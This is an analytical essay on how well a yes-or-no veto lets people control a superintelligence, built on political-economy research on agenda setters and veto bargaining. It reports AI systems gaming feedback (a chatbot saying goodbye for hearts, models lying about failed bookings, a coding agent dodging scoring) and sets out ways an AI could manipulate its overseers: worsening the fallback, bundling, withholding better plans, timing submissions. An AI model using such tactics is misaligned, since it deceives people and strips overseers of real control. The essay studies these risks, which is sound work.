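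Approval can also reward behaviour unrelated to flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained partly on the heart emojis that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28 percent more hearts than the version without this training, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained chatbot began to say goodbye almost four times as often, sometimes turn after turn to people who were not leaving. The hearts showed which messages people liked, but not that a farewell is welcome only at the end of a conversation.

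Models can also learn much worse ways of winning approval, such as lying to users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model was supposed to book tickets with a tool that failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another test, only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement, for example to take drugs. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Other AI models played the users, and the researchers designed the situations to be exploitable, so the results show that this training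 can produce such behaviour but not how often it would. They do suggest that a trial with a few typical reviewers could miss the problem.

A model can also keep its score up by avoiding judgement. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two cases from Cursor's coding agent in 2026. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail and thereby avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Without a correction, it would have made fewer and fewer edits.

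The engineers noticed both tricks and changed the scoring. They argue that real users, who are trying to get something done, are harder to cheat than an artificial test, and that each attempt reveals a flaw the engineers can fix. This is a fair defence of the method for code, but it depends on engineers who can change how the machine learns, whereas the holder of a bare veto can only refuse again. If a superintelligence had learned to avoid refusals, it might find ways to act that did not count as submitting a plan.

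### The regret button

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the extreme case of a machine that avoids refusals. Its "Outcome Pump" is a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device has no mind and simply performs rejection sampling on possible futures. Every rejected future disappears, so failed tries have no consequences. A user in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets the device to favour futures in which the mother is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

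The device has an Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, a reset is almost certain, which seems to protect him from any result he would hate. He cannot remember ever pressing it. As he reaches for it after the explosion, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes him.

The button fails because the pump discards only the futures in which the user presses it, so a future he regrets still passes if he dies before he can press it. Any machine that tries to minimise refusals has the same problem. It can do so by making plans that people like, making bad plans look good, or making people unable to refuse, and the number of refusals doesn't show which it did.

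The designers of a veto could avoid this by letting a refusal stop the plan without lowering any score. The machine would then have less reason to prevent refusals, though it might still do so to get its plans through. But it would also learn nothing from refusals, so the veto would again only stop plans. Designers who also want guidance have to let the answers change how the machine behaves. The safest way is probably to have the machine treat the answers as evidence of what people want, because it would then lose information by preventing a refusal. Training it simply to get more approvals is easier, but that method produced the chatbot's goodbyes.

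Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in 2024 because readers had taken it to mean that a superintelligence could not understand human values. He said the essay was about how much information it takes to specify those values, which matters for what a machine would need to want. If a superintelligence understood people well enough to narrow 1,024 plans to the two they would like best, a single answer could settle the choice, because the number of answers needed depends on how much the machine does not yet know. But a machine can know exactly what people want and still aim at something else, and in that case telling it again what they want would make no difference.

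### The nearest unblocked strategy

A machine with the wrong aim may respond to a refusal by proposing almost the same thing, because the refusal rules out one plan without changing the aim. Yudkowsky called this the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers forbid this, so it turns to cocaine. They forbid every drug on the official list, so it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it plans to pay humans to do so, and later to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin voluntarily.

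A machine will replace a vetoed option with a similar one only if it is searching for whatever best achieves its goal, the goal differs from what people really value, and there are too many similar options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a player barred from the centre cannot find another square that works almost like it, because there are only nine squares and anyone can check them all. In chemistry, there is nearly always another molecule that works almost the same way. Companies do something similar when a government bans a profitable practice and they switch to one just inside the law.

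How much information a refusal carries depends on how broadly the machine interprets it. If the judge rejects one plan out of 1,024 and the machine crosses out only that plan, her no has supplied about 0.0014 of the ten bits. If the machine also crosses out every similar plan, she has told it much more, but the machine decides which plans are similar. She may have refused the heroin plan because of the drug, the lack of consent or the cost, and the machine can't tell which from a bare no.

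Arbital recommends that an AI choose only from kinds of action that people have approved, rather than from everything they haven't forbidden. Requiring prior approval, unlike a right to object, does something similar for individual plans, because even a slightly altered plan needs a new yes. But the judge still has to catch every bad variation. If she has an independent 95 percent chance of catching each one, there is a 64 percent chance that she will miss at least one of twenty.

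The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, agreed with most of this reasoning but doubted that anyone would build such a machine. He thought that an AI that maximised an explicit goal, limited only by a list of forbidden methods, was so obviously hopeless a design that reasonable people would work on something else. If he is right, a well-designed superintelligence would rarely propose a near copy of a plan that people had refused, because it would rate the copy almost as low as they rated the original. A run of near copies would therefore be a strong sign that the machine had the wrong goal. The judge could learn this from the proposals, but a bare veto would not let her change the goal.

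## What can the writer of the proposals gain from someone who can only say yes or no?

A superintelligence that can predict people's answers has no reason to submit plans they will refuse. It can submit whichever plan suits it best among those they would accept. Anyone who writes proposals for others to vote on has some of this advantage. Economists have tried to measure it, mostly in American school districts where officials write the budget and residents can only vote for or against it.

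### The take-it-or-leave-it model

Economists often assumed that a majority vote on public spending gives the median voter what she wants. Half of the other voters want to spend more than she does, and half want to spend less. If two candidates compete for office, each does best by promising the amount she prefers, because otherwise a rival could win by promising something closer to it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that this reasoning applies only when there is a rival. In many votes only one body can put a proposal on the ballot, and the median voter cannot hold out for her preferred budget because nobody else can offer it.

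In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law first fixes a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The proposer, whom they call the setter, then names one amount, and each voter votes for whichever of the two she prefers. If a majority votes yes, the proposed amount becomes the budget. Otherwise the fallback takes effect. The setter knows what every voter wants and tries to get the largest budget that will pass. The motive need not be greed, as Romer and Rosenthal had in mind people like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that what they provide is important to the community.

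A setter facing a single veto holder works out her *acceptance set*, which is all the proposals she would prefer to the fallback, and picks the one it likes best. Her own favourite is in the set, but the setter has no reason to choose it unless their tastes coincide.

The acceptance set grows as the fallback gets worse, because any proposal that beats a good fallback also beats a bad one. Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size should not depend on the condition of the old one. But voters who can only say yes or no compare the new bridge with the old one, so the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement they will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a replacement so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

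The model also implies that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal called seemingly perverse. When every dollar needs approval, rejecting the budget leaves voters with no schools, so they will accept a very large one. Some guaranteed money for schools lets voters refuse the rest and still have schools.

### The model on a line

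Suppose a superintelligence manages the climate of a hot city, and its plans differ only in how many degrees they would cool it. The human who holds the veto wants the city 3 degrees cooler, and she dislikes each degree of error equally, whether the city is too warm or too cold. If she refuses a plan, the temperature stays as it is. This fallback of 0 is 3 degrees from her ideal, so she will accept any plan that cools the city by 0 to 6 degrees.

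An AI that wants the city 10 degrees cooler, perhaps because its computers run better in the cold, proposes 6. She says yes, and the city is now 3 degrees too cold for her instead of 3 degrees too warm. She is no better off than if she had refused. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter who is indifferent says yes. If she would say no, the AI can propose 5.99.)

The same reasoning gives the other results below. The last column shows what the AI would do if it needed nobody's approval.

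| Human's ideal | Fallback | AI's ideal | Human accepts | Result | Result with no veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 to 6 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −5 | 10 | −5 to 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 10 |

An AI whose ideal is 4 gets 4. This is a good result for the human, but it comes from the AI's preferences, since the AI would have chosen 4 even if it didn't need her approval.

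If the AI's ideal is −2, meaning it wants the city 2 degrees warmer, the temperature stays the same. She would refuse any plan to warm the city, and the AI prefers the present temperature to any plan she would accept. The veto saves her from 2 degrees of extra heat but gets her none of the cooling she wants, although the AI could easily provide it.

In the fourth case, a heatwave is coming, and the city will warm by 5 degrees if she refuses the AI's proposal. She now accepts up to 11 degrees of cooling, so the AI gets the full 10 it wants. The veto is worth nothing to her here, although she has the same formal power as in the first case, where the veto saved her from 4 degrees of unwanted cold.

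The last row is the strangest. When her ideal moves from 3 to 4, the result moves from 6 to 8. By the earlier test of control, whether a different wish would have produced a different outcome, she seems to have some influence. Yet the result moves by twice as much as her ideal did, and leaves her 4 degrees from what she wants, exactly as far as the fallback would have. The highest number she will accept is

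2 × her ideal − the fallback

and an AI with a more extreme ideal proposes that number. It takes account of her wishes only to find out how much she will put up with. A test of control therefore has to ask whether the outcome moves to match what people want, and not just whether it moves.

### What the AI has to know

The results of 6 and 8 depend on the AI knowing exactly where her acceptance set ends. So does the finding that she gains nothing over the fallback. Suppose instead that it knows only that her ideal lies somewhere between 2 and 4, with every value equally likely. The highest number she will accept then lies between 4 and 8. If the AI's ideal is 10 and it also counts each degree equally, a proposal of x between 4 and 8 has a chance of (8 − x)/4 of passing, and its expected gain over the fallback is

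x(8 − x)/4

This is greatest at 4, which is certain to pass. If her ideal is 3, the AI's ignorance of it leaves her 1 degree from what she wants instead of 3 degrees.

Greater ignorance on the AI's part has a worse effect. If her ideal could be anywhere between 1 and 5, the same calculation leads the AI to propose 5, and she has a 3 in 8 chance of refusing. Refusals never occur in the original model because the setter knows how much it can ask for. A refusal means that someone has misjudged, and it may leave both sides with a fallback that neither wanted.

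Other results require the AI to know much less. An AI whose ideal is 4 only has to know that 4 is acceptable. An AI whose ideal is −2 will not propose cooling, however little it knows about her. Her protection against anything worse than the fallback depends on her own knowledge, not the AI's, because she has to judge correctly whether a plan is better than the fallback.

The exact version of the model is a rough approximation for a school board, but it may be a fairly good one for a superintelligence that has years of the same person's answers to learn from.

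### Withholding and bundling

On a line, a proposer can only ask for too much or too little. Real plans differ in many ways, which gives the proposer more options. For example, it can avoid ever proposing the plan the veto holder would like best. In *The Case for Empowering Shareholders*, the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk (2003) describes this in company law. In most large American companies, shareholders vote on changes to the company's charter, which is its constitution, but only the directors can propose a change. Bebchuk imagines three possible amendments, A, B and C, all of which both shareholders and managers prefer to the present charter. The shareholders like A best and C least, and the managers have the opposite order. The managers propose C, and the shareholders approve it because it is better than the present charter and nobody has offered them A.

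Bebchuk thinks the two sides might settle on B if both could make proposals. The shareholders' veto guarantees only that the result will be no worse for them than the present charter.

The managers in this example can describe C with complete accuracy, and the shareholders can understand it perfectly. A veto over a superintelligence could fail in the same way even if the machine described its plan honestly and people understood it, because an accurate description of one plan need not include the better plans that the machine left out. The shareholders can at least imagine amendment A, but people offered a cure by a superintelligence might not know that a better one was possible.

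A second option would also weaken a proposer's power, since voters could then compare the two options rather than one with the fallback. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) uses this kind of model to predict that a proposer who may offer two budgets at once should offer only one. People reviewing a superintelligence's plans should therefore not expect more than one option unless the rules require it or the superintelligence is disposed to help.

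Bundling works differently, because the proposer offers something people want. Suppose a cure for malaria is worth 10 to the veto holder, and giving the machine permanent control of the power stations would leave her 9 worse off. If the machine proposed the two separately, she would accept the cure, refuse the rest and gain 10. If the cure comes only with the power stations, she gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so she accepts. A machine that knew these values exactly could keep adding conditions until the package was barely worth having, so the most valuable plans could carry the worst conditions. Bundling works as long as she cannot strike out single items.

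Proposers can sometimes choose when to ask, and even whom. In *When Voters Make Laws*, Garrett and McCubbins (2008) studied local votes on borrowing for public buildings. Officials can wait for an election in which mostly supporters are likely to vote. In June 2006, a hospital district in San Diego County asked voters to approve up to $596 million of borrowing, but the measure failed. A similar measure later that year won about 65 percent of the vote but needed two thirds. The district then considered redrawing its boundaries to include residents who might be more favourable. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage if it could choose which committee reviewed a plan, or submit the plan when the most sceptical member was away.

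### School budgets in Oregon

In a proper test of the model, otherwise similar places would have different fallbacks. Oregon came close to providing one by accident. A school board there could spend a certain amount without a vote, and needed the voters' approval for anything more. Romer and Rosenthal give a slightly simplified formula for that amount:

base × 1.06^(year − 1916)

The base depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so nobody running a school in the 1970s had chosen it. By 1976 the formula had multiplied the 1916 amount by about 33, but the base was still low where that amount had been very small, and in many districts it was zero. The model predicts that districts with a low fallback should spend more, because their boards could threaten voters with something worse. If the median voter were getting her way, the fallback should make no difference to spending.

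Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) summarise the Oregon research in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*. Districts whose fallback was so low that a no vote threatened to close the schools spent an estimated 15 percent more per pupil than districts whose fallback was just enough to keep schools open. Some boards held no vote because their fallback already allowed them to spend a good deal. Together, these boards spent over 99 percent of what they were allowed to spend without voter approval.

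An extra 15 percent is a substantial gain for a proposer, though well below what the line example might suggest. In that example, a proposer who wants as much as possible gets twice what the voter wants when the fallback is zero. The boards may have wanted only somewhat more than their voters did, or may have been unsure how much they could ask for. This also wasn't a true experiment, since places that spent little on schools in 1916 may have differed in other ways sixty years later.

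A later change in the law provides a second test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had a "safety net" that let a district whose voters refused a new budget spend at least as many dollars as it had the year before. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compares budgets under the old and new rules and finds that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a bad fallback. The boards still made all the proposals and voters could still only accept or reject them, but rejecting a budget now did less harm.

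Designers of a veto over a superintelligence should therefore care at least as much about the fallback as about the voting procedure. The strictest arrangement, in which everything stops unless people renew their approval, may not be the safest. Romer and Rosenthal considered a similar idea, popular in Congress in the 1970s, of making federal programmes justify their whole budget from zero every few years. They warned that this might strengthen agencies whose programmes people could not do without, because Congress would approve almost anything to keep those programmes running. If a city depends on a machine for its water, a rule that turns off the machine whenever the committee refuses a plan would strengthen the machine in the same way.

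Oregon's legislature could improve the fallback because the school boards did not control it, and the 1978 model likewise assumes that the setter cannot change it. That assumption may not hold for a superintelligence, which might run the fallback systems itself. In the city example, an AI that wants 10 degrees of cooling gets only 6 when the fallback is 0. If the AI let the old cooling system decay until a refusal would mean 4 degrees of warming, the human would accept any plan for up to 10 degrees of cooling. The AI would not have to submit this neglect for approval unless the rules counted it as a plan.

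### School budgets in New York

New York had a more comfortable fallback. If voters there rejected a school budget, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget that kept the schools open, though it might have to cut extras such as sports against other schools. Romer and colleagues studied the budget votes for the 1975–76 school year in 544 districts outside the cities. Voters rejected 142 of the budgets on the first vote.

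They used vote margins to infer what the boards wanted. A board that tries to get the largest budget that will pass should win or lose narrowly, while a board that proposes what the median voter wants should usually win easily. The results differed with the size of the district.

| Pupils in the district | Number of districts | Average yes vote | Defeated at first vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9 percent | 21 percent |
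| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0 percent | 31 percent |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9 percent | 46 percent |

Boards in large districts, but not small ones, appear to have asked for as much as their voters would approve. Romer and colleagues suggest that voters in large districts have more trouble getting information and less reason to try. When defeated boards tried again, the yes vote averaged close to 50 percent in districts of every size, which also fits the idea that the boards that lost were those asking for as much as they could get.

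A less sinister explanation is that people in large districts may disagree more about what schools should cost, in which case even a moderate budget would win by less. Romer and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations statistically and concluded that differences of opinion probably accounted for most of the effect of district size on the vote. They also estimated that a district with 10,000 pupils would spend 9.6 percent more per pupil than an otherwise similar one with 1,000, but they could not tell from their data how much of this was due to ambitious boards. The link between spending and votes was clearer. In a typical district, spending 11 percent above the usual level for its income and costs turned an expected win with 53.4 percent of the vote into an expected narrow defeat.

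New York is therefore weaker evidence than Oregon that proposers exploit voters. It is better evidence that they don't always do so, since boards in small districts had the same monopoly on proposals as boards in large ones but mostly submitted budgets their voters liked.

### A veto that works in one direction

One person also holds the veto over American federal spending bills, as in the line example. Congress writes the bill, and the president can sign or refuse it. If they have not agreed by the start of the financial year, Congress passes a temporary measure that usually keeps an agency at last year's spending or at the lower figure in a pending bill, so the fallback is normally low.

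If the fallback is 0, a president can use the threat of a veto to lower spending but not to raise it. Suppose he wants to spend 3 and Congress wants to spend 10. The threat brings the bill down to 6, just as it did for the human. If Congress instead wants to spend 2, the president would like more, but a veto would give him 0, so he signs. Congress would pass the same bill even if he wanted 30.

In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, Kiewiet and McCubbins (1988) tested this using 1,230 yearly decisions on the budgets of 43 federal agencies and programmes from 1948 to 1979. When the president wanted to spend less than Congress did, a request for 10 percent more growth went with about 10 percent more growth in the agency's budget, but when he wanted to spend more, it went with only about 4.6 percent. Presidents vetoed 18 spending bills in those years, and never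 because a bill spent too little.

Kiewiet and McCubbins could not observe what members of Congress privately wanted, so they inferred it from whether the final amount was above or below the president's request. Sorting the cases this way could by itself produce part of the difference. They corrected for this by using estimated probabilities instead of a simple division into two groups, and the difference remained. The absence of vetoes over low spending supports the same conclusion and does not depend on statistical estimates.

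The model predicts that a president who wants more spending should have no influence, but 4.6 percent is clearly above zero. Kiewiet and McCubbins suggest that presidents have other means of persuasion, such as popularity and favours, and that Congress passes spending in large bills that leave room for trades.

The direction of the veto's influence depends on the fallback, which is what happens if a proposal is rejected. Farm price supports were an exception to the usual pattern because, without a new law, they reverted to the high levels of a 1938 act. On that issue, the veto could help only a president who wanted to spend more than Congress did. For a superintelligence, the usual fallback would presumably be that nothing new happens. The veto would then give people some leverage over plans that went too far, but none over plans that did too little.

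### Shareholders and their directors

School voters and presidents know roughly as much about money as the people who write the budgets. Shareholders are closer to humans reviewing a superintelligence, because they own a company but depend on experts who know far more about running it. American law leaves nearly all of a company's decisions to its directors. Shareholders can veto a few of the largest, such as mergers, but cannot initiate them.

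Bebchuk (2005), in *The Case for Increasing Shareholder Power*, argued that this leaves shareholders too weak. He wanted them to be able to propose and adopt changes to the company's charter, or move the company to a state with different laws. They could use this power to give themselves a say over certain later business decisions, such as whether to sell the company. To prevent rash changes, the law might require shareholders to approve them at two annual meetings in a row. He expected shareholders to use the power rarely. Its main benefit would be that directors would propose better changes themselves, knowing that shareholders could act without them.

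Shareholders can already dismiss directors who ignore them, but Bebchuk replied that this is another kind of bundling. In 1995 the investor Kirk Kerkorian wanted the carmaker Chrysler to hand most of its $7 billion in cash to its shareholders. Many of them apparently agreed, but they could only force the decision by voting in Kerkorian's team, and they thought the existing managers ran the company well. Kerkorian eventually settled for much less than he had wanted. An off switch for a superintelligence would have a similar problem, because people who objected to one of its policies would have to give up everything it did well.

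Another objection is that directors know more than shareholders do. Bebchuk thought this was a good reason for shareholders to defer to directors most of the time, but a poor reason to force them to. The owner of a building may leave nearly everything to a local manager, who knows the property better, and still have the right to give orders. The knowledge gap would be much greater with a superintelligence, so people would be wise to defer more often, though they might also be worse at recognising when they should not.

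In *Director Primacy and Shareholder Disempowerment*, the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge (2006) accepted Bebchuk's account of shareholders' weakness but rejected his remedy. He took that weakness as evidence for his own view that directors, not shareholders, are meant to run companies. He also asked why the market had not already produced companies that give shareholders more power, if doing so made companies more valuable. Founders who sell shares to the public want a high price, and investors should pay more for shares that come with useful rights. If few companies offer such rights, perhaps investors prefer to leave decisions to directors.

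Bebchuk had anticipated this in 2003, arguing that most states' laws largely prevented companies from adopting the arrangement, and that a company selling shares for the first time would be reluctant to try something so unconventional. Letting more people make proposals is also risky. In *Shareholder Empowerment*, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2012) showed in a theoretical model that a right to propose can restrain self-interested managers, but can also lead them to make bad decisions to placate extreme groups of shareholders.

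Bainbridge's argument has some force for companies, because there are thousands of them and investors can take their money elsewhere, but very little for a superintelligence that governs the only world people have. Nobody could compare its results with those of a rival that gave people more say, and people who disliked the arrangement could not leave. The lack of a better arrangement would therefore not be evidence that people were content with the existing one. Shareholders also elect the directors, which holders of a bare veto cannot do, so if Bebchuk is right about how little shareholders can achieve, veto holders are in a worse position.

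### When the AI wants what people want

All these proposers wanted different things from what the people voting on their proposals wanted. School boards wanted larger budgets, and managers wanted to keep their jobs and their companies' cash. An AI might instead want the same thing as the human who accepts or rejects its proposals. If its ideal is 3, as hers is, it proposes 3 whatever the fallback is, and she loses nothing by being unable to write proposals. It has no reason to withhold the plan that is best for her, because it wants to carry out that plan too. It might still bundle things together, but only when they work better together.

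The parallel with school boards and directors therefore does not hold for an AI that fully shares human aims, and is weaker for one that nearly does. As with the AI whose ideal is 4, a good outcome would not be due to the veto.

It would also be hard to tell from people's answers which kind of AI they had, because a single veto holder would accept both 3 and 6. In New York, researchers could learn something about a school board from whether it won with 64 percent of the vote or 50. Designers could copy this by giving the veto to a large group and publishing the count. If an AI's plans kept passing by one or two votes, that would suggest, but not prove, that it was asking for as much as people would accept.

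## Can refusal, or the threat of it, change what is proposed?

A proposer that is unsure what people will accept has to offer more than the least it thinks they would accept, and people can try to raise the offer further by threatening to refuse, or by refusing and waiting for something better. This is the best case for a bare veto, because a superintelligence that expected a refusal might offer more than it would like to, even if people hardly ever refused.

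### Vetoes that never happen

Most research on this question concerns American presidents. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) explains that if Congress knew exactly which bills the president would sign, it would never send him one he would refuse. The veto would still change the law, because Congress would make whatever concessions it needed to get his signature. *Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) quotes the political scientist Herman Finer, who described the veto as an unspoken threat that wins "timely and obvious surrenders".

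How often people use a veto doesn't show how strong it is. In 1975, voters in New York rejected about a quarter of school budgets at the first vote. *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022) reports that from 2015 to 2019 they rejected between 0.7 and 2.4 percent a year. School boards may now ask for less, or they may have become better at judging how much they can ask for. Similarly, a committee that had approved every plan a superintelligence submitted for ten years could not tell from that record whether the superintelligence was asking for less or had become better at judging what the committee would approve.

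When the proposer knows everything, actually refusing gains nothing further. Take again the human who wants her city 3 degrees cooler and the AI that wants 10 and so proposes 6. Refusing won't bring her a better offer, because at its last opportunity the AI will propose 6 again, which is worth no more to her than the fallback. She therefore has nothing to wait for in the round before that, or in any earlier one. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that this holds even if the offers can go on for ever. To do better, she needs a way to commit herself in advance to refusing, or the AI has to be uncertain about her.

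### Pledging to refuse

Politicians limit their own later choices by making promises that would be embarrassing to break. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) describes a model by Ingberman and Yao in which a president pledges to veto any bill outside a certain range and is penalized if he breaks the pledge.

Suppose the human in the hot city wants 3 degrees of cooling and pledges to refuse any plan for more, and breaking her word would be as bad for her as 3 degrees of discomfort. If the AI proposes 4, accepting would leave her 1 degree too cold and break her pledge, which together are as bad as 4 degrees of discomfort. Refusing would leave her only 3 degrees too hot. She would refuse, and the AI knows this, so it proposes 3. She gets exactly what she wants even though the AI knows everything about her. If breaking her word were only as bad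 as 1 degree of discomfort, the AI could get her to accept 5.

A pledge like this gives her some power to direct what the AI proposes, since the AI has to meet her terms. But she has to know what terms to set, so although she can hold out for 3 degrees of cooling, she can't hold out for a cure she has never imagined.

Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 443 bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress, as the proposer, often made concessions after these threats. It gave in completely on 10 bills, made some concession on 63, and made none on 33. These proportions are not typical of all threats, because the researchers included every vetoed bill above a certain importance but only a sample of the signed ones, and left out bills that never passed.

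The pledge model fit the evidence poorly. Presidents signed 27 of the bills on which Congress had met only some of their objections, and after correcting for the sampling, Cameron and colleagues estimated that about half of all threatened bills ended this way. But presidents vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress had not moved. Their threats seem to have been serious opening bids rather than binding promises.

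### Threats that are only words

A threat to refuse can change the proposal even if the veto holder can break it without penalty, provided the proposer is unsure what the veto holder wants. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) analyses a game in which the veto holder speaks first, the proposer then makes one proposal, and the veto holder accepts or refuses it.

Suppose the AI that wants 10 degrees of cooling thinks it is equally likely to be facing any of three people, who want 3, 5.5 and 9 degrees and would accept at most 6, 11 and 18. If the person says nothing, the AI does best to propose 10, which two of the three would accept. That gives it 6.7 degrees on average, compared with 6 if it proposes 6, which all three would accept.

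Now suppose the human speaks first. Someone who wants 9 says "go ahead", because she prefers 10 to any compromise. Someone who wants 5.5 and someone who wants 3 both say "I may refuse". The AI then thinks 10 has only an even chance of passing, which is worth 5 to it, so it proposes 6, which both would accept. The person who wants 5.5 was bluffing, since she would have accepted 10, and her bluff got her nearly what she wanted. The person who wants 3 is still no better off than under the fallback. The AI gains too, because it no longer makes a proposal that one of them would refuse.

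Matthews proved that talk of this kind can lead to at most two proposals: the proposer's favourite and one compromise. Suppose the AI offered two compromises, 6 and 8, in response to different speeches. Someone whose speech led to 8 must be only just willing to accept it, or the AI would have asked for more. She is indifferent between 8 and no cooling at all, so she would prefer 6 and make the other speech.

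However long and detailed the human's speech is, then, it has no more effect than one more answer to a yes-or-no question. Sometimes it has no effect at all, because it is also possible that everyone threatens and the proposer ignores them. In *Veto Threats*, the compromise is also the only proposal that the veto holder ever refuses, since some who threaten would not accept even that. These limits apply when the parties' aims conflict. If an AI wanted to give the human what she wanted, she would have no reason to exaggerate, and it could take her speech at face value.

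### Refusing and waiting for a better offer

An actual refusal is more convincing than a spoken threat to refuse. Romer and Rosenthal extended their model of school budgets to boards that could hold several votes, and it predicted that a board would propose a large budget first and a smaller one after each defeat. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) tested this prediction in 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Voters approved 69 budgets at the first attempt and rejected 42.

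The rejections hardly changed the budgets. On the second attempt, 16 boards asked for the same amount, three asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their request by more than 2 percent. The average request fell from $985 to $973 per pupil. Even so, 25 of the 42 budgets passed on the second attempt, and the rest passed on the third or fourth.

Ladha and colleagues suggest that the defeat of a budget affected voters more than school boards. Once the schools might really close, parents who had stayed at home came out to vote, and some opponents may have changed their minds. They cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more mothers of schoolchildren voted the second time. A superintelligence could likewise resubmit the same plan until its opponents grew tired or frightened, unless the rules prevented it.

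The European Parliament got much more from a refusal in 2010. SWIFT, a company in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks, and the United States Treasury wanted to search them for signs of terrorist financing. European governments negotiated an interim agreement to allow this. Parliament could accept or reject the agreement but not amend it, and in February it voted 378 to 196 to reject it.

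In July it approved a new version by 484 votes to 109. The new version required Europol, the European Union's police agency, to check each American request before SWIFT handed over data. It also placed a European overseer in Washington to monitor the searches, strengthened Europeans' rights to challenge misuse of their data, and committed the European Commission to study a European system that might replace the bulk transfers.

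Several things helped Parliament. SWIFT had recently stopped keeping copies of its European messages in the United States, so a refusal cut the Treasury off from data it wanted. Parliament had held this power for little more than two months, and nobody could be sure how members would use it. They could also explain what they objected to, so the negotiators did not have to guess. A machine that lost little from a refusal, and was given no explanation for it, would have less reason to improve its offer and less information about how to do so.

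The concessions were also weaker in practice than on paper. In 2011 the body that supervised Europol's handling of personal data reported that the American requests were too vague to check properly, and that Europol had approved them anyway.

### Coase's argument and leapfrogging

In theory, a patient veto holder could do better than the European Parliament. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling something durable would find it hard to keep the price high. Once the keenest customers have bought, the seller will cut the price to attract the rest. The keenest customers can foresee this, so they wait.

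Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, asked whether the same thing happens to a proposer who does not know the veto holder's ideal and can keep making offers. They found that it can, if neither side minds waiting much. The AI begins by asking for a lot but comes down quickly, and the human gets roughly her ideal, unless that ideal is extreme. For example, if she might want anything from no cooling to 10 degrees, she gets roughly the amount she wants. This is the most favourable result for someone who holds a veto without commitment.

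But Ali and colleagues also found a pattern in which the proposer does nearly as well as it would if it could commit to a strategy in advance. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the human wants 6 degrees of cooling and a 20 percent chance that she wants 4. She would accept up to 12 degrees if she wants 6, and up to 8 if she wants 4. If the AI starts at 10 and comes down, it will end at 8, because a human who wants 6 will reject 10 and wait for 8.

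Instead, the AI can start by offering just under 2 degrees of cooling. A human who wants 4 accepts, because that is better than nothing and she does not expect a better offer. A human who wants 6 refuses, which reveals what she wants. The AI then proposes 10 and never comes down, because it knows that she prefers 10 to no cooling at all. The AI gets about 8.4 degrees on average instead of 8. The human who wants 6 ends up 4 degrees from her ideal, when haggling would have left her 2 degrees away.

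Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. In their general model, haggling and leapfrogging can both be stable. They suggest that norms, meaning shared expectations about how the bargaining will go, determine which one occurs. Designers could try to establish a norm that a superintelligence responds to a refusal by moving towards what people want, but a norm lasts only while both sides expect it to.

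In Evdokimov's model, the proposer asks for less after a refusal but may still gain from being able to try again, even just once. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the human wants 5 degrees and a 70 percent chance that she wants 2. With one attempt, the AI's best proposal is 4, which she would accept in either case. With two, it can propose 6 and then, if she refuses, 4. If she wants 5, she accepts 6, since waiting for 4 would bring her no closer to her ideal. The average accepted proposal therefore rises from 4 to 4.6.

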